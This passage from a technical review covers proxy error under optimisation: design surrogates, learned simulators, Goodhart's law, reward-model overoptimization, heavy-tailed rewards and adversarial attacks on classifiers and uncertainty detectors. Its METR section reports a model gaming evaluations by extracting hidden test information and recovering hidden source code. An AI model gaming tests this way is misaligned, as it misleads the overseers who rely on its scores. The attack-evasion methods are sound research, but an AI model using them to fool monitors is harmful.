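where q_y is the model refitted with (x, y) included and the sum runs over all values y′. Close to the data, a false y conflicts with its neighbours, so even the refitted model gives it a low probability. Far from the data, a flexible model can fit almost any y without conflict, and the method reports high uncertainty.

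The model has to be flexible for this to work. For the straight lines above, with the noise level held at 0.075, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.5 at x = 5, which is twice the ensemble's spread but still far below the error of 20. Similarly, Fu and Levine's bound on the method's error limits the distance from the true function only if that function lies within the model class.

The practical version, NEMO, maintains one network for each of 20 or 40 bands of y and updates them as the search moves. Fu and Levine compared it with other methods on six design problems, scoring each method by the best of its 128 designs, averaged over 16 runs. On the fluorescent protein, NEMO reached 3.36. Gradient ascent reached 2.89 on a single network and 2.92 on the average of an ensemble, both worse than the best protein in the data. On a superconductor problem, NEMO scored 127, compared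 with 88 for the ensemble and 74 for the best material in the data.

These scores need some caution because nobody made the proteins or the materials, and the "true" values came from another trained model. A score far above anything in the data could itself be an error. NEMO's other large gain was on a controller for a simulated hopping robot. *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* (Tan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) leaves that problem out of its tests because of a bug in the benchmark's implementation.

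Tan and colleagues also ran gradient ascent on single networks and ensembles for five problems. They scaled the scores so that the worst design in the full collection gets 0 and the best gets 1, and they trained the networks only on the lower-scoring part. On Ant, where the task is to design the body shape of a simulated walking robot, the best design in the training data scored 0.57. The search reached 0.27 with one network, 0.31 with the average of an ensemble, and 0.28 with the lowest prediction of any member. This suggests that no member gave the bad designs low predictions, because using the lowest prediction should then have steered the search away from them.

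Searching beyond the training data doesn't always end this badly. On three of the five problems, plain gradient ascent easily beat the best design in the training data. The largest gain, from 0.44 to 0.97, was in a search for DNA sequences that bind a particular protein. Those sequences have eight letters, so only 65,536 exist, and a search cannot get very far from known ones.

### Ranking designs instead of predicting their values

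Tan and colleagues think the field has worried about the wrong kind of error. To find the best design, a search only needs a surrogate that ranks designs correctly, even if its predicted values are wrong. If the surrogate is f̂(x) = h(f(x)), where f is the true function and h is strictly increasing, then f̂ and f have their maximum at the same design. A surrogate that overstated every positive value a hundredfold would be useless for forecasting, but the search would still find the best design.

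To test this, they trained five types of surrogate, eight times each, and measured each model's error on good designs held out of the training data. They then ran gradient ascent and compared the models' ranking by error with their ranking by the final design's score. They made the same comparison using a measure of how well each model orders designs, which is the share of its top k designs that belong to the true top k, averaged over all k. In the table, 1 means that the better model always produced the better design, and 0 means no relationship.

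| Problem | Correlation for squared error | Correlation for ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Ant (robot body) | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| D'Kitty (robot body) | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Superconductor | −0.12 | 0.10 |
| TF-Bind-8 (DNA, 8 letters) | −0.24 | 0.52 |
| TF-Bind-10 (DNA, 10 letters) | −0.57 | −0.09 |

Squared error did not predict how well a search turned out, and on three of the problems the more accurate surrogates tended to give worse designs. This is good evidence against choosing a surrogate by its accuracy on held-out data. The evidence for choosing one by how well it orders designs is weaker, since the correlations average only 0.26. Neither measure predicts very well, possibly because held-out designs differ from the designs that a search reaches.

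The paper's own method trains the surrogate with a ranking loss, which compares whole lists of designs, and its best version had the best average rank among 22 methods. But the ranking loss doesn't seem to be the main reason for that result. When Tan and colleagues changed only the loss in plain gradient ascent, the score on Ant rose from 0.273 to 0.280, still less than half the best training design's score. When they kept the rest of their method but went back to squared error, it scored 0.933 on Ant instead of 0.949, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

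The straight-line example suggests why a ranking loss can't solve the problem by itself. The line ranks all the measured designs correctly because the true curve rises between 0 and 1, but it ranks every pair of designs beyond 1 backwards because the curve falls there. A perfect ranking on the data is therefore no more reliable outside it than an accurate prediction is. A ranking loss can still help when some of the measurements are bad. In one of the paper's examples, a single wildly wrong value makes the slope of a least-squares line negative, while a ranking loss keeps it positive.

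Tan and colleagues are right that someone who will build the top-ranked design regardless needs only the ranking. But many designers also have to decide whether the new design is worth building, or whether it is safe. For that they need to know the predicted value and how wrong it may be, which a ranking doesn't tell them.

### Learned simulators

In model-based reinforcement learning, the surrogate is a learned simulator, or world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Developers train an agent inside it to save time or to avoid breaking a real robot. Each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction, so small errors can lead a simulated run into states the training data doesn't cover, even if no single action was unusual.

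*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes an agent that crosses a maze in three steps instead of seven because its simulator lets it pass through a wall. A planner looking for the shortest route will use a false gap like this whenever it saves steps, while a false wall can only make the maze look harder. The chosen route therefore tends to contain the errors that make it look better than it is.

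The agent can lose more when the simulated runs are longer. In *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) give a lower bound on a policy's true return, which is its simulated return minus a quantity C. To get C, they take the worst mismatch between simulator and reality in the region the agent uses, add it up over all the steps before each moment, and then add those totals together. If the worst mismatch is ε at every step and later rewards count as much as early ones, C is proportional to 55ε for a run of 10 steps and to 5,050ε for a run of 100. Short runs keep C small but make the agent short-sighted. Frauenknecht and colleagues prefer instead to use the simulator only where the mismatch is small.

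Nobody can measure the mismatch without the real system, so they use ensemble disagreement as a stand-in and stop a simulated run when the disagreement passes a threshold. They state that this assumes "sufficient model capacity", which the straight-line ensemble lacks. Still, a threshold can work with a less accurate uncertainty estimate than an interval needs, because the estimate only has to be larger outside the data than inside, as the straight-line ensemble's is. Its spread never exceeds about 0.03 on the data, and a search with that value as its threshold would stop at about x = 1, the true optimum. With a threshold of 0.1, the search would continue to about x = 2.5, where the ensemble predicts 2.7 and the true value is −1.25. No threshold would have helped with Fu and Levine's sine curve in the places where the networks agreed on wrong values.

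A small one-wheeled robot learned to race with this approach and clearly outperformed a conventional controller after 11 minutes of real driving. Frauenknecht and colleagues tested methods they had developed themselves. The robot sent back new data after every round, which corrected the simulator where the agent had been. The result supports the threshold combined with fresh measurements, but doesn't show how the threshold would perform on a fixed dataset.

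Bhamidipaty and colleagues try to repair the simulator instead of restricting its use. They show a judge two simulated moves and ask which is more realistic, starting from the states where the ensemble disagrees most. In ten-by-ten mazes, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6% to 97.2%. The same number of comparisons from randomly chosen states raised it to 93.2%, so the disagreement helped locate errors. In larger mazes, the advantage was only about two percentage points.

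The judge was a program that knew the true maze, so human judges might do worse. The experiment also measured the simulator's accuracy, not whether an agent could still exploit it. If each of the 100 cells allows four moves, an error rate of 2.8% means the simulator is wrong about 11 or so of the 400 moves, and a planner needs only one that takes it through a wall in its way.

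## How the error of a proxy grows with the strength of the search

If a simulated maze has a gap in a wall that the real maze lacks, a planner that compares a handful of routes may never find it, but a planner that compares every route will. The same model can therefore do little harm under a weak search and a lot under a strong one, so we need to know how the error changes as the search gets stronger.

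### Goodhart's law and its variants

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people start using them to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy value also selects for noise, which is the optimizer's curse. In the extremal variant, selection leads into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds, as when a search moves beyond the range of the data. One cause is a model that is too simple, like the straight line fitted to a curve in the previous section. Another is a change of regime; for example, wind gauges may read too low above their design limit.

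In the causal variant, somebody acts on the system and the action itself breaks the relationship. A wind-speed model may be right about a valley until a developer fills the valley with windmills, which change the wind. In the adversarial variant, another agent games the proxy to serve its own goals. The usual example, possibly a legend, is that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people started breeding them. The distinction depends on whether the person acting is also the one using the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant treat a teacher who changes pupils' grades as a causal case if the teacher uses the grades as a measure, and as a different case if the teacher is responding to someone else's use of them.

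*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional variant doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about. This is fair, because noise weakens a regularity without making it collapse. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this variant the easiest to beat, since Bayesian methods correct it. It compares the step from regressional to extremal with the step from interpolation to extrapolation. The regressional and extremal variants also respond differently to a stronger search.

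### How fast the largest error grows

Suppose K options have independent normal errors X(1), …, X(K) with mean zero and variance v, and let L be the largest of them. For any positive number t,

exp(t E[L]) ≤ E[exp(tL)] ≤ Σ E[exp(tX(i))] = K exp(t²v/2).

The first inequality holds because the exponential function curves upwards, so its average is at least its value at the average. The second holds because exp(tL) is one of the K positive terms in the sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

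E[L] ≤ (ln K)/t + tv/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln K / v), where it equals √(2v ln K). This upper limit holds whether or not the errors are independent. When they are independent, the ratio of the average largest error to the upper limit approaches 1 as K grows, so the average largest error grows as √(2v ln K).

We can also derive the KL divergence of best of K, which the first section gave without proof. Let u be the share of reference options that score below the chosen one. For a random option, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of K, it has density K u^(K−1), which is also the factor by which the search makes that option more likely. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor under the new density, ln K + (K − 1) E[ln u]. Since E[ln u] = −1/K, the result is ln K − (K − 1)/K.

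| K | KL divergence | Average largest error (v = 1) | √(2 ln K) | √(2 KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 3.44 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 4.86 | 5.26 | 5.06 |

Going from 1,000 candidates to a million adds only 1.62 to the overstatement. The last column comes from an argument that *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses to limit how much true value a search can gain. If the errors are normal across the reference distribution, the same argument shows that no search can push the average error above √(2v KL). This makes the square root of the KL divergence a natural unit for the strength of the search.

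If the true values are also normal, with variance s², and independent of the errors, the shrinkage formula applies at every strength of search. The true value then rises by a fraction s²/(s² + v) of the proxy's gain, so a stronger search always finds better options. If the true value instead starts to fall as the search gets stronger, the cause must be something other than independent normal noise.

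### The founding experiment

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy for human judgement, but measuring its errors precisely would take very many human labels.

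Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by letting a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and Gao and colleagues used 90% of them to train smaller proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then searched for answers that a proxy scored highly and checked what the gold model gave them. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence and R(d) for the average gold score, set to zero before the search. The fitted laws were

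R(d) = d(α − βd) for best of K,

R(d) = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy and on the search method.

Both curves rise and then fall. The curve for best of K peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at a KL divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 candidates, and losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion candidates. Reinforcement learning can reach a much larger KL divergence with less effort, because each step starts from the policy that the last step produced. Without a penalty, its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, whereas for best of K it grows only with ln K.

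Gao and colleagues chose the law for best of K after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. That successful prediction is much better evidence for the law than a good fit to known data. Gao and colleagues are less confident in the reinforcement learning law near d = 0, where it implies an infinite slope.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score began to fall later. Proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The size of the language model mattered surprisingly little. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from the search than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher score, but both peaked at almost the same divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

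KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much optimisation different methods apply. A change in style that affects neither the proxy score nor the true score still increases it, and reinforcement learning reached the same result as best of K only at a much larger KL divergence. When Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

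Gao and colleagues interpret α as reflecting regressional error and β as reflecting mostly extremal error, which comes from answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. The experiment doesn't test this interpretation directly, but the interpretation agrees with the calculation for normal noise, which can't produce a fall in the gold score. The laws describe only the gold score. Calculating the overstatement also requires the proxy score, for which Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula. If the proxy score grows roughly in proportion to d, as it seemed to do at high divergences, the overstatement under best of K contains the term βd² and would eventually grow like ln K, faster than the √(ln K) of pure selection.

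The gold model is itself a reward model and may share errors with the proxies, so the gap between a proxy and real people's judgments could differ from the gap between the proxy and the gold model. Gao and colleagues also note that their language models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that the laws may not hold for models that can.

### What later work found

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested the reinforcement learning law on methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4 judging the answers, the law fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. The rise and fall in answer quality therefore doesn't depend on exploiting a separate reward model.

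Aouad and colleagues asked how much the search can gain from a given amount of preference data. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. If the data contain M comparisons, and a share p of all answers suits a given prompt, the gain in true reward is at most

σ √(2 min{KL, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The second term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and nothing is known about the rest. The search can at best pick the best of the roughly 2pM answers that appear in the data and suit the prompt, so the calculation for the largest of K errors applies again. Beyond a divergence of about ln(pM), a stronger search can't be expected to help.

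They checked this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and picking the best of up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest gold score reached, compared with 80.3% for √M. But ln M explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it fit slightly better than √(ln M). So the experiment is good evidence that the benefit of more data grows slowly, but weak evidence for the exact formula. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(ln M) rises by only 40%.

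Aouad and colleagues say their bounds explain the square-root law of Gao and colleagues. The bounds explain the initial rise in true reward and a ceiling on it, but not the fall. The ideal proxy in their proof is a posterior mean, which remains right on average after selection, so a stronger search never reduces the true reward. In the experiment, they also used the gold model to find the best K for each proxy, which a developer without a gold model can't do.

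Other recent work suggests that real reward models have both random and systematic errors. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the models' scores for one answer varied widely. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, studied models that estimate the chance of finishing a partly solved problem correctly. The estimates were too high on average when the language model finishing the problem was weaker than the one used to generate the training data. Averaging over candidates does not remove this kind of bias.

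### When errors have heavy tails

The square-root results assume that very large errors are extremely rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than every exponential exp(−tx). For example, an error that exceeds x with probability 1/x³ is heavy-tailed, while a normally distributed error is light-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy score is heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

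Take the error with tail 1/x³, for x of at least 1. Under the reference distribution, one answer in a billion has an error above 1,000. Now suppose a policy gives such an answer 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. Its KL divergence is

0.01 × ln(0.01/10⁻⁹) + 0.99 × ln 0.99 ≈ 0.15.

Errors above 1,000 average 1,500 in this distribution, so the average proxy score rises by about 15. With a normal error of the same standard deviation, the score could rise by at most about 0.5 at this divergence. If the policy instead gives an answer with an error above a million once in every 1,000 answers, the average score rises by about 1,500 and the divergence drops to 0.03. This is possible because the divergence depends on the logarithm of how rare an answer was, and the size of the error grows much faster than that logarithm.

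If true value is independent of the error, answers with extreme errors are no better than ordinary ones, so the policy gains no true value by producing them. To keep the policy close to the reference policy, RLHF usually subtracts a penalty from the proxy score, proportional to the KL divergence between the two policies. With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can keep this penalty small and still get a huge proxy score with no gain in true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, but they don't prove that training finds them. They think training with a fixed penalty weight would more likely increase both the proxy score and the divergence.

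Light tails can give the opposite result. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to exp(λU), where U is the proxy score and λ grows as the penalty weakens. If U is the sum of a true value V and an independent error X, this factor splits into exp(λV) × exp(λX). Answers with a high true value therefore become more likely regardless of the error. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the average true value rises without limit as the penalty weakens, if V has no upper limit.

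This conclusion needs a stronger assumption than light tails as the paper defines them. Suppose the error is exponential with mean 1 and the true value is exponential with mean 0.5, both of which count as light-tailed. Among answers whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, the average true value levels off at 1 as the threshold rises, while the error keeps growing. The paper's theorem about thresholds excludes this case. Its theorem about KL penalties doesn't, although no policy is optimal in this case if the penalty is weak enough. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) likewise finds only a very weak effect for normal errors. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, it finds a negative correlation between proxy and goal among the top scores.

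Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true value is standard normal, and the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 if the true value lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every true value. But almost every answer with a proxy score above 6 is a mediocre answer with a large error. Such answers are about a million times as common as answers with a true value above 6. As the threshold rises, the average true value tends to 1, not 0 as they state, because answers with true values just below 1 need the smallest error to pass. Their point still holds, because the average stops growing. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a formal account that doesn't assume independence.

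To see which kind of tail real reward models have, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random strings and 16,000 generated by a language model. Most of the score distributions looked approximately normal, though one for random strings was ambiguous. They also searched for strings that one reward model scored very highly. Using the best of these 1% of the time would raise the average score by less than 0.03, at a divergence of 13.35. Best of K would need about 1.7 million candidates to reach that divergence. This is reasonable evidence that heavy tails weren't a problem for the two reward models tested. It is weaker evidence about the errors themselves, because the test measured total scores and the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings.

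If the errors in the experiment by Gao and colleagues had been light-tailed and independent of true value, the gold score should not have fallen. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depended on true value, so that features which earned undeserved reward also made the answers worse. They don't rule out heavy tails either. A developer who finds light tails in a reward model's scores therefore can't conclude that a strong search is safe.

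### An interval that leaves out gaming

Gaming a proxy adds an error that repeated measurement doesn't reveal. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR uses its tests as a proxy for the ability to do real work. It estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In some tasks, Sol used intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests, and in another it recovered hidden source code that described the expected answer.

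METR's standard rule counts such attempts as failures, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. R&D World also reports the estimate without them.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
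| Count as successes | over 270 hours | outside the tests' reliable range |

The interval from 5 to 40 hours contains neither of the other two estimates. On a logarithmic scale, 270 hours is two and a half times as far from 11.3 as the interval's upper end is. The interval from 13 to 11,400 hours contains 270 only because it is so wide, and it still excludes 11.3. It is that wide because leaving out the cheating attempts removed the data for several of the longest tasks. Even before that, only five of the suite's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

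The intervals don't include the effect of changing the scoring rule, because they measure how much the result would vary with a different sample of tasks under the same rule. Suppose a model takes a simpler test of 100 tasks, solving 50 honestly, passing 20 by cheating and failing 30. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success, each with a margin of about 10 points. With 10,000 tasks and the same proportions, the margins shrink to about 1 point, but the two rates are still 20 points apart.

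Each of the three rules has a flaw. Counting cheating as failure understates ability if the model could have solved some of the tasks it cheated on without cheating. Counting it as success measures the ability to pass the test by any means. Leaving those tasks out assumes that the model would have done about as well on them as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mostly when it is stuck.

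Readers can't detect the problem from the width of the interval either. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for an earlier model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, ran from 5 to 66 hours around an estimate of 12. Sol's interval under the standard rule is narrower, yet METR considered none of its three figures for Sol a robust measurement. Even a model that never cheats may do worse outside the tests. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using internal data from OpenAI and Google, that real work is messier than tasks a computer can grade, and that benchmark horizons overstate how well models can do such work.

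On 5 November 2026, METR published an estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models are improving than before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that an index of Anthropic's own benchmarks gave a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate was about two, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the real improvement. The index's 95% interval doesn't account for that possible error.

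## Adversarial examples and attacks on the confidence score

A search can find a large error close to the data. An adversarial example differs only slightly from an ordinary input, but the model gets it wrong. An attacker might start with a photograph of a dog that a classifier labels correctly, then look for the slight change in the pixels that most lowers the score for "dog". This is the same method as a design search that follows the gradient of a predicted value, except that the attacker wants the model to be wrong and must keep the change small.

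### Ten thousand small changes

Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of 10,000 inputs, each weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, and every input is changed by 0.01, up or down. Each change moves the score by 0.001. If a coin toss decides the direction of each change, most of these shifts cancel out, and the total shift has a standard deviation of √10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1. If an attacker chooses the directions so that every change lowers the score, the score falls by 10,000 × 0.001 = 10.

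Suppose also that the score is the log-odds of the label "dog", so a score of 3 means 95% confidence. The random change typically leaves the confidence between about 94.8% and 95.7%. The chosen change lowers the score to −7, which means 99.9% confidence that the picture does not show a dog.

Random testing would practically never find this. The largest of a million random shifts would be about 0.49, and the chance that any single one reaches 3 is below 10⁻¹⁹⁵. Picking one particular pattern of ups and downs out of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ has a KL divergence of 10,000 × ln 2, or about 6,900, while the best of a million random changes has a divergence of 12.8. Yet the attacker can find the pattern with one calculation, because the gradient of a weighted sum is the list of weights.

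*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) proposed that small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in the score. If each input can change by at most a fixed amount, the effect of an attack can grow in proportion to the number of inputs n, while the effect of random changes grows only with √n. To attack a neural network, the attacker calculates the gradient at the current input and moves each pixel a fixed amount in the harmful direction. Stronger attacks repeat this with smaller steps and return to the permitted range whenever they leave it.

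Changing the input causes an error only if the true label stays the same. If the true label depended on exactly the same weighted sum as the model's prediction, the attack would change both, and the model would still be right. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) formalises this for linear classifiers by requiring the change to cross the model's decision boundary but not the true one.

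The weighted-sum example shows that many harmless changes can add up to a harmful one, but it isn't an accurate model of what happens inside a real network. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that real networks are more non-linear in the direction of an attack than in random directions, which contradicts the assumption behind the linear explanation.

The gap between random and chosen changes also exists in networks. Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, attacked an ordinary network that classified images of digits. With the larger of their two limits on the change, random noise altered 3% of the labels and the attack altered 97%. The network's predictions were also less spread out over the labels for the attacked images than for the noisy ones, so it was more certain about the images it mostly got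 wrong.

### Searching for an input that looks certain

An attacker can also target a defence that rejects inputs about which the model is uncertain. The uncertainty estimate is itself a function of the input, so the attacker can search for an input that the model misclassifies with low uncertainty.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detection methods. One ran the network 30 times with dropout and rejected an input if the predictions varied by more than a threshold. Against a strong attack not designed to evade the detector, this method detected 75% of adversarial examples on handwritten digits and 95% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

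They then adapted the attack to evade the detector. Their first attempt failed because the way they had combined the two goals gave the search poor gradients, and the detector still caught 60% of the examples. For the second attempt, they took several fixed versions of the network, each with different parts switched off, and searched for a change that made all of them give the same wrong label. This fooled the detector 98% of the time, because the versions all made the same mistake and so their predictions hardly varied.

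If Carlini and Wagner had stopped after their first attempt, the detector would have looked fairly robust, so a failed attack is weak evidence that no successful attack exists.

The detector did make the attack harder. The changes to the colour photographs had to be about five times larger, though they were still invisible, and the changes to the digits were close to visible. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten defences they hadn't completely broken. Two of the others trained a network to recognise adversarial examples, and caught about 98% of the adversarial digits when the attack wasn't designed to evade them. Once the attack was adapted to evade them, it always succeeded, with changes only about 10% larger.

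Another detector estimated the density of the training data from the network's internal values, on the assumption that adversarial examples lie where the data are sparse. For 80% of the colour photographs, the adversarial example had a higher estimated density than the original, even though the attack was not designed to fool the detector. An estimate of distance from the data can therefore fail in the same way as the classifier.

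### Spoiling the confidence and leaving the labels alone

An attacker can also distort a classifier's confidence scores without changing any of its predicted labels. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, lowered a classifier's confidence in its correct answers and raised its confidence in its wrong ones. If a change to an input would have altered the predicted label, the attack halved the change and tried again. Monitoring accuracy alone would not reveal such an attack, because the labels stay the same.

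The measure of damage was the error rate among the most confident predictions, averaged over all the shares of predictions one might keep. EfficientNetB0, a network that labels 77.67% of ImageNet photographs correctly, had an average error rate of 6.9% before the attack. Random confidence would have given 22.3%, the same as its overall error rate. An attack with full access to the network raised the average to 55.3%, close to the 55.8% that would result from ranking every wrong answer above every right one. After the attack, nearly all of the most confident 20% of predictions would have been wrong.

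The average change was 0.0026 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than one brightness step in an ordinary image file. Attackers who could only query the network for its labels used other networks as stand-ins and did less damage. With changes of about 0.03, they raised the average error rate to 30.1%, still worse than random. Larger ensembles were more resistant, but the error rate of a five-network ensemble still reached 38.1% when the stand-ins were networks of the same type.

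The attack requires knowing which answers are right. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that an attacker could get the right answers from another accurate model, or may not care which answers are right. For example, someone who wants a lender to go bankrupt could raise the model's confidence in every decision to approve a loan.

*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) extends these attacks to Bayesian models, which predict a probability distribution for the outcome. Its methods can push the average of this distribution towards a target, or push the entire distribution, including its spread, towards one the attacker has chosen. The simplest test uses a linear regression with two features, 700 training cases and noise with a standard deviation of 1. The true average outcome is twice the second feature minus the first.

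When both features are zero, the outcome averages zero. To get a prediction of 3, an attacker must alter the reported features by a total distance of about 1.34, which raises the model's predicted standard deviation by only about 0.1%. Nothing is wrong with the model, and its uncertainty would be correct for a case that really had those features. But the reported features no longer describe the actual case, and the model cannot detect this.

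Attackers can also tamper with the training data. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (2025) showed that removing some data points and repeating others can raise or lower a regression's estimated uncertainty about a slope.

Someone who controls the model can search over modelling choices instead of inputs. Cavus (2026), in *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?*, trained up to 20 models on each of nine credit datasets and adjusted their probabilities with three standard calibration methods. Adjusting a model that was already well calibrated could worsen its calibration and make it disagree more with equally accurate models about individual applicants. A lender with 20 models and four versions of each, one unadjusted and three adjusted, has 80 defensible ways to decide a borderline case. Cavus argues that the lender could pick a version that gives the answer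 it prefers and still pass an audit of overall performance. The study shows that there is room for this manipulation but gives no evidence that anyone has done it.

### Are Bayesian neural networks harder to fool?

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single set of weights, and it averages the predictions of networks drawn from that distribution. These predictions should differ where the data don't determine the answer, so one might expect their average to be uncertain on adversarial examples.

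Gal and Smith proved that an idealised network of this kind has no adversarial examples. The network must classify all its training points correctly and give the same prediction under every transformation that leaves the true label unchanged, such as shifting a digit to the left. Its uncertainty must also be high everywhere except in small neighbourhoods around the training points and their transformed copies. The prediction changes too little within a neighbourhood to alter the label, and the network isn't confident outside the neighbourhoods, so it can't be both confident and wrong about any input.

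The proof depends mainly on the condition on uncertainty. Gal and Smith point out that they proved what follows if such a network exists, not that one exists. To approximate such a network, they used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method of sampling networks that researchers regard as the gold standard. With the larger changes, the attack altered 32% of the labels and random noise altered 23%, a far smaller gap than the 97% and 3% for the ordinary network. Dropout, which needs much less computation, left "holes" far from the data where the model was confident about meaningless images. Gal and Smith found these holes by checking the model's confidence at many points, without using gradients.

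Other researchers also reported that Bayesian networks were robust, but some of their tests were weak. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*, Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021) found much higher robustness against attacks they had generated for an ordinary network, which is weak evidence of robustness against attacks aimed at the Bayesian one. *Comment on Adv-BNN* (2019) had already shown that the accuracy of one defended network fell when the attack accounted for the network's randomness.

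Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, checked the published code behind several of these claims and found errors in the attacks. All the programs applied the softmax twice. The code behind two of the papers also averaged the gradients of the sampled networks instead of taking the gradient of their average prediction, and numerical problems reduced many of those gradients to zero. These two papers had reported 97% accuracy under attack for a network trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, but with the errors fixed, its accuracy was 2.2%. In new tests on three image collections, Bayesian networks did no better than ordinary ones, even when the attacks made smaller changes to the images.

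Feng and colleagues also tested whether uncertainty could at least identify the attacked images. They mixed ordinary and attacked images in equal parts, rejected the most uncertain ones, and averaged the accuracy on the rest over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. If the network gets every ordinary image right and every attacked one wrong, a perfect detector scores 87.5%, a random one 50%, and the worst 12.5%. The table gives the results for handwritten digits.

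| How the Bayesian network was trained | Half with random noise | Half under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 99.95% | 60% |
| Dropout | 99.97% | 27% |
| Variational inference over weights | 99.98% | 20% |
| Variational inference over functions | 98.84% | 18% |

Noise with a standard deviation equal to the largest change that the attack could make to a pixel did almost no harm. Under attack, three of the four methods did much worse than random rejection because they were more certain about the attacked images than about the ordinary ones. Feng and colleagues say that all four failed, which slightly overstates the failure of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, since its uncertainty still carried some information about the digits. On pictures of clothing, it scored 41%, also worse than random.

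These results show that even the best available approximation is far from the ideal, but they don't refute Gal and Smith's theorem. Researchers have since moved on to training networks explicitly for robustness. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) trains Bayesian networks against simulated attackers, including a mixture of several attack types, and tests them with Feng and colleagues' combined attack on accuracy and uncertainty.

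### Proteins that maximise a predictor's confidence

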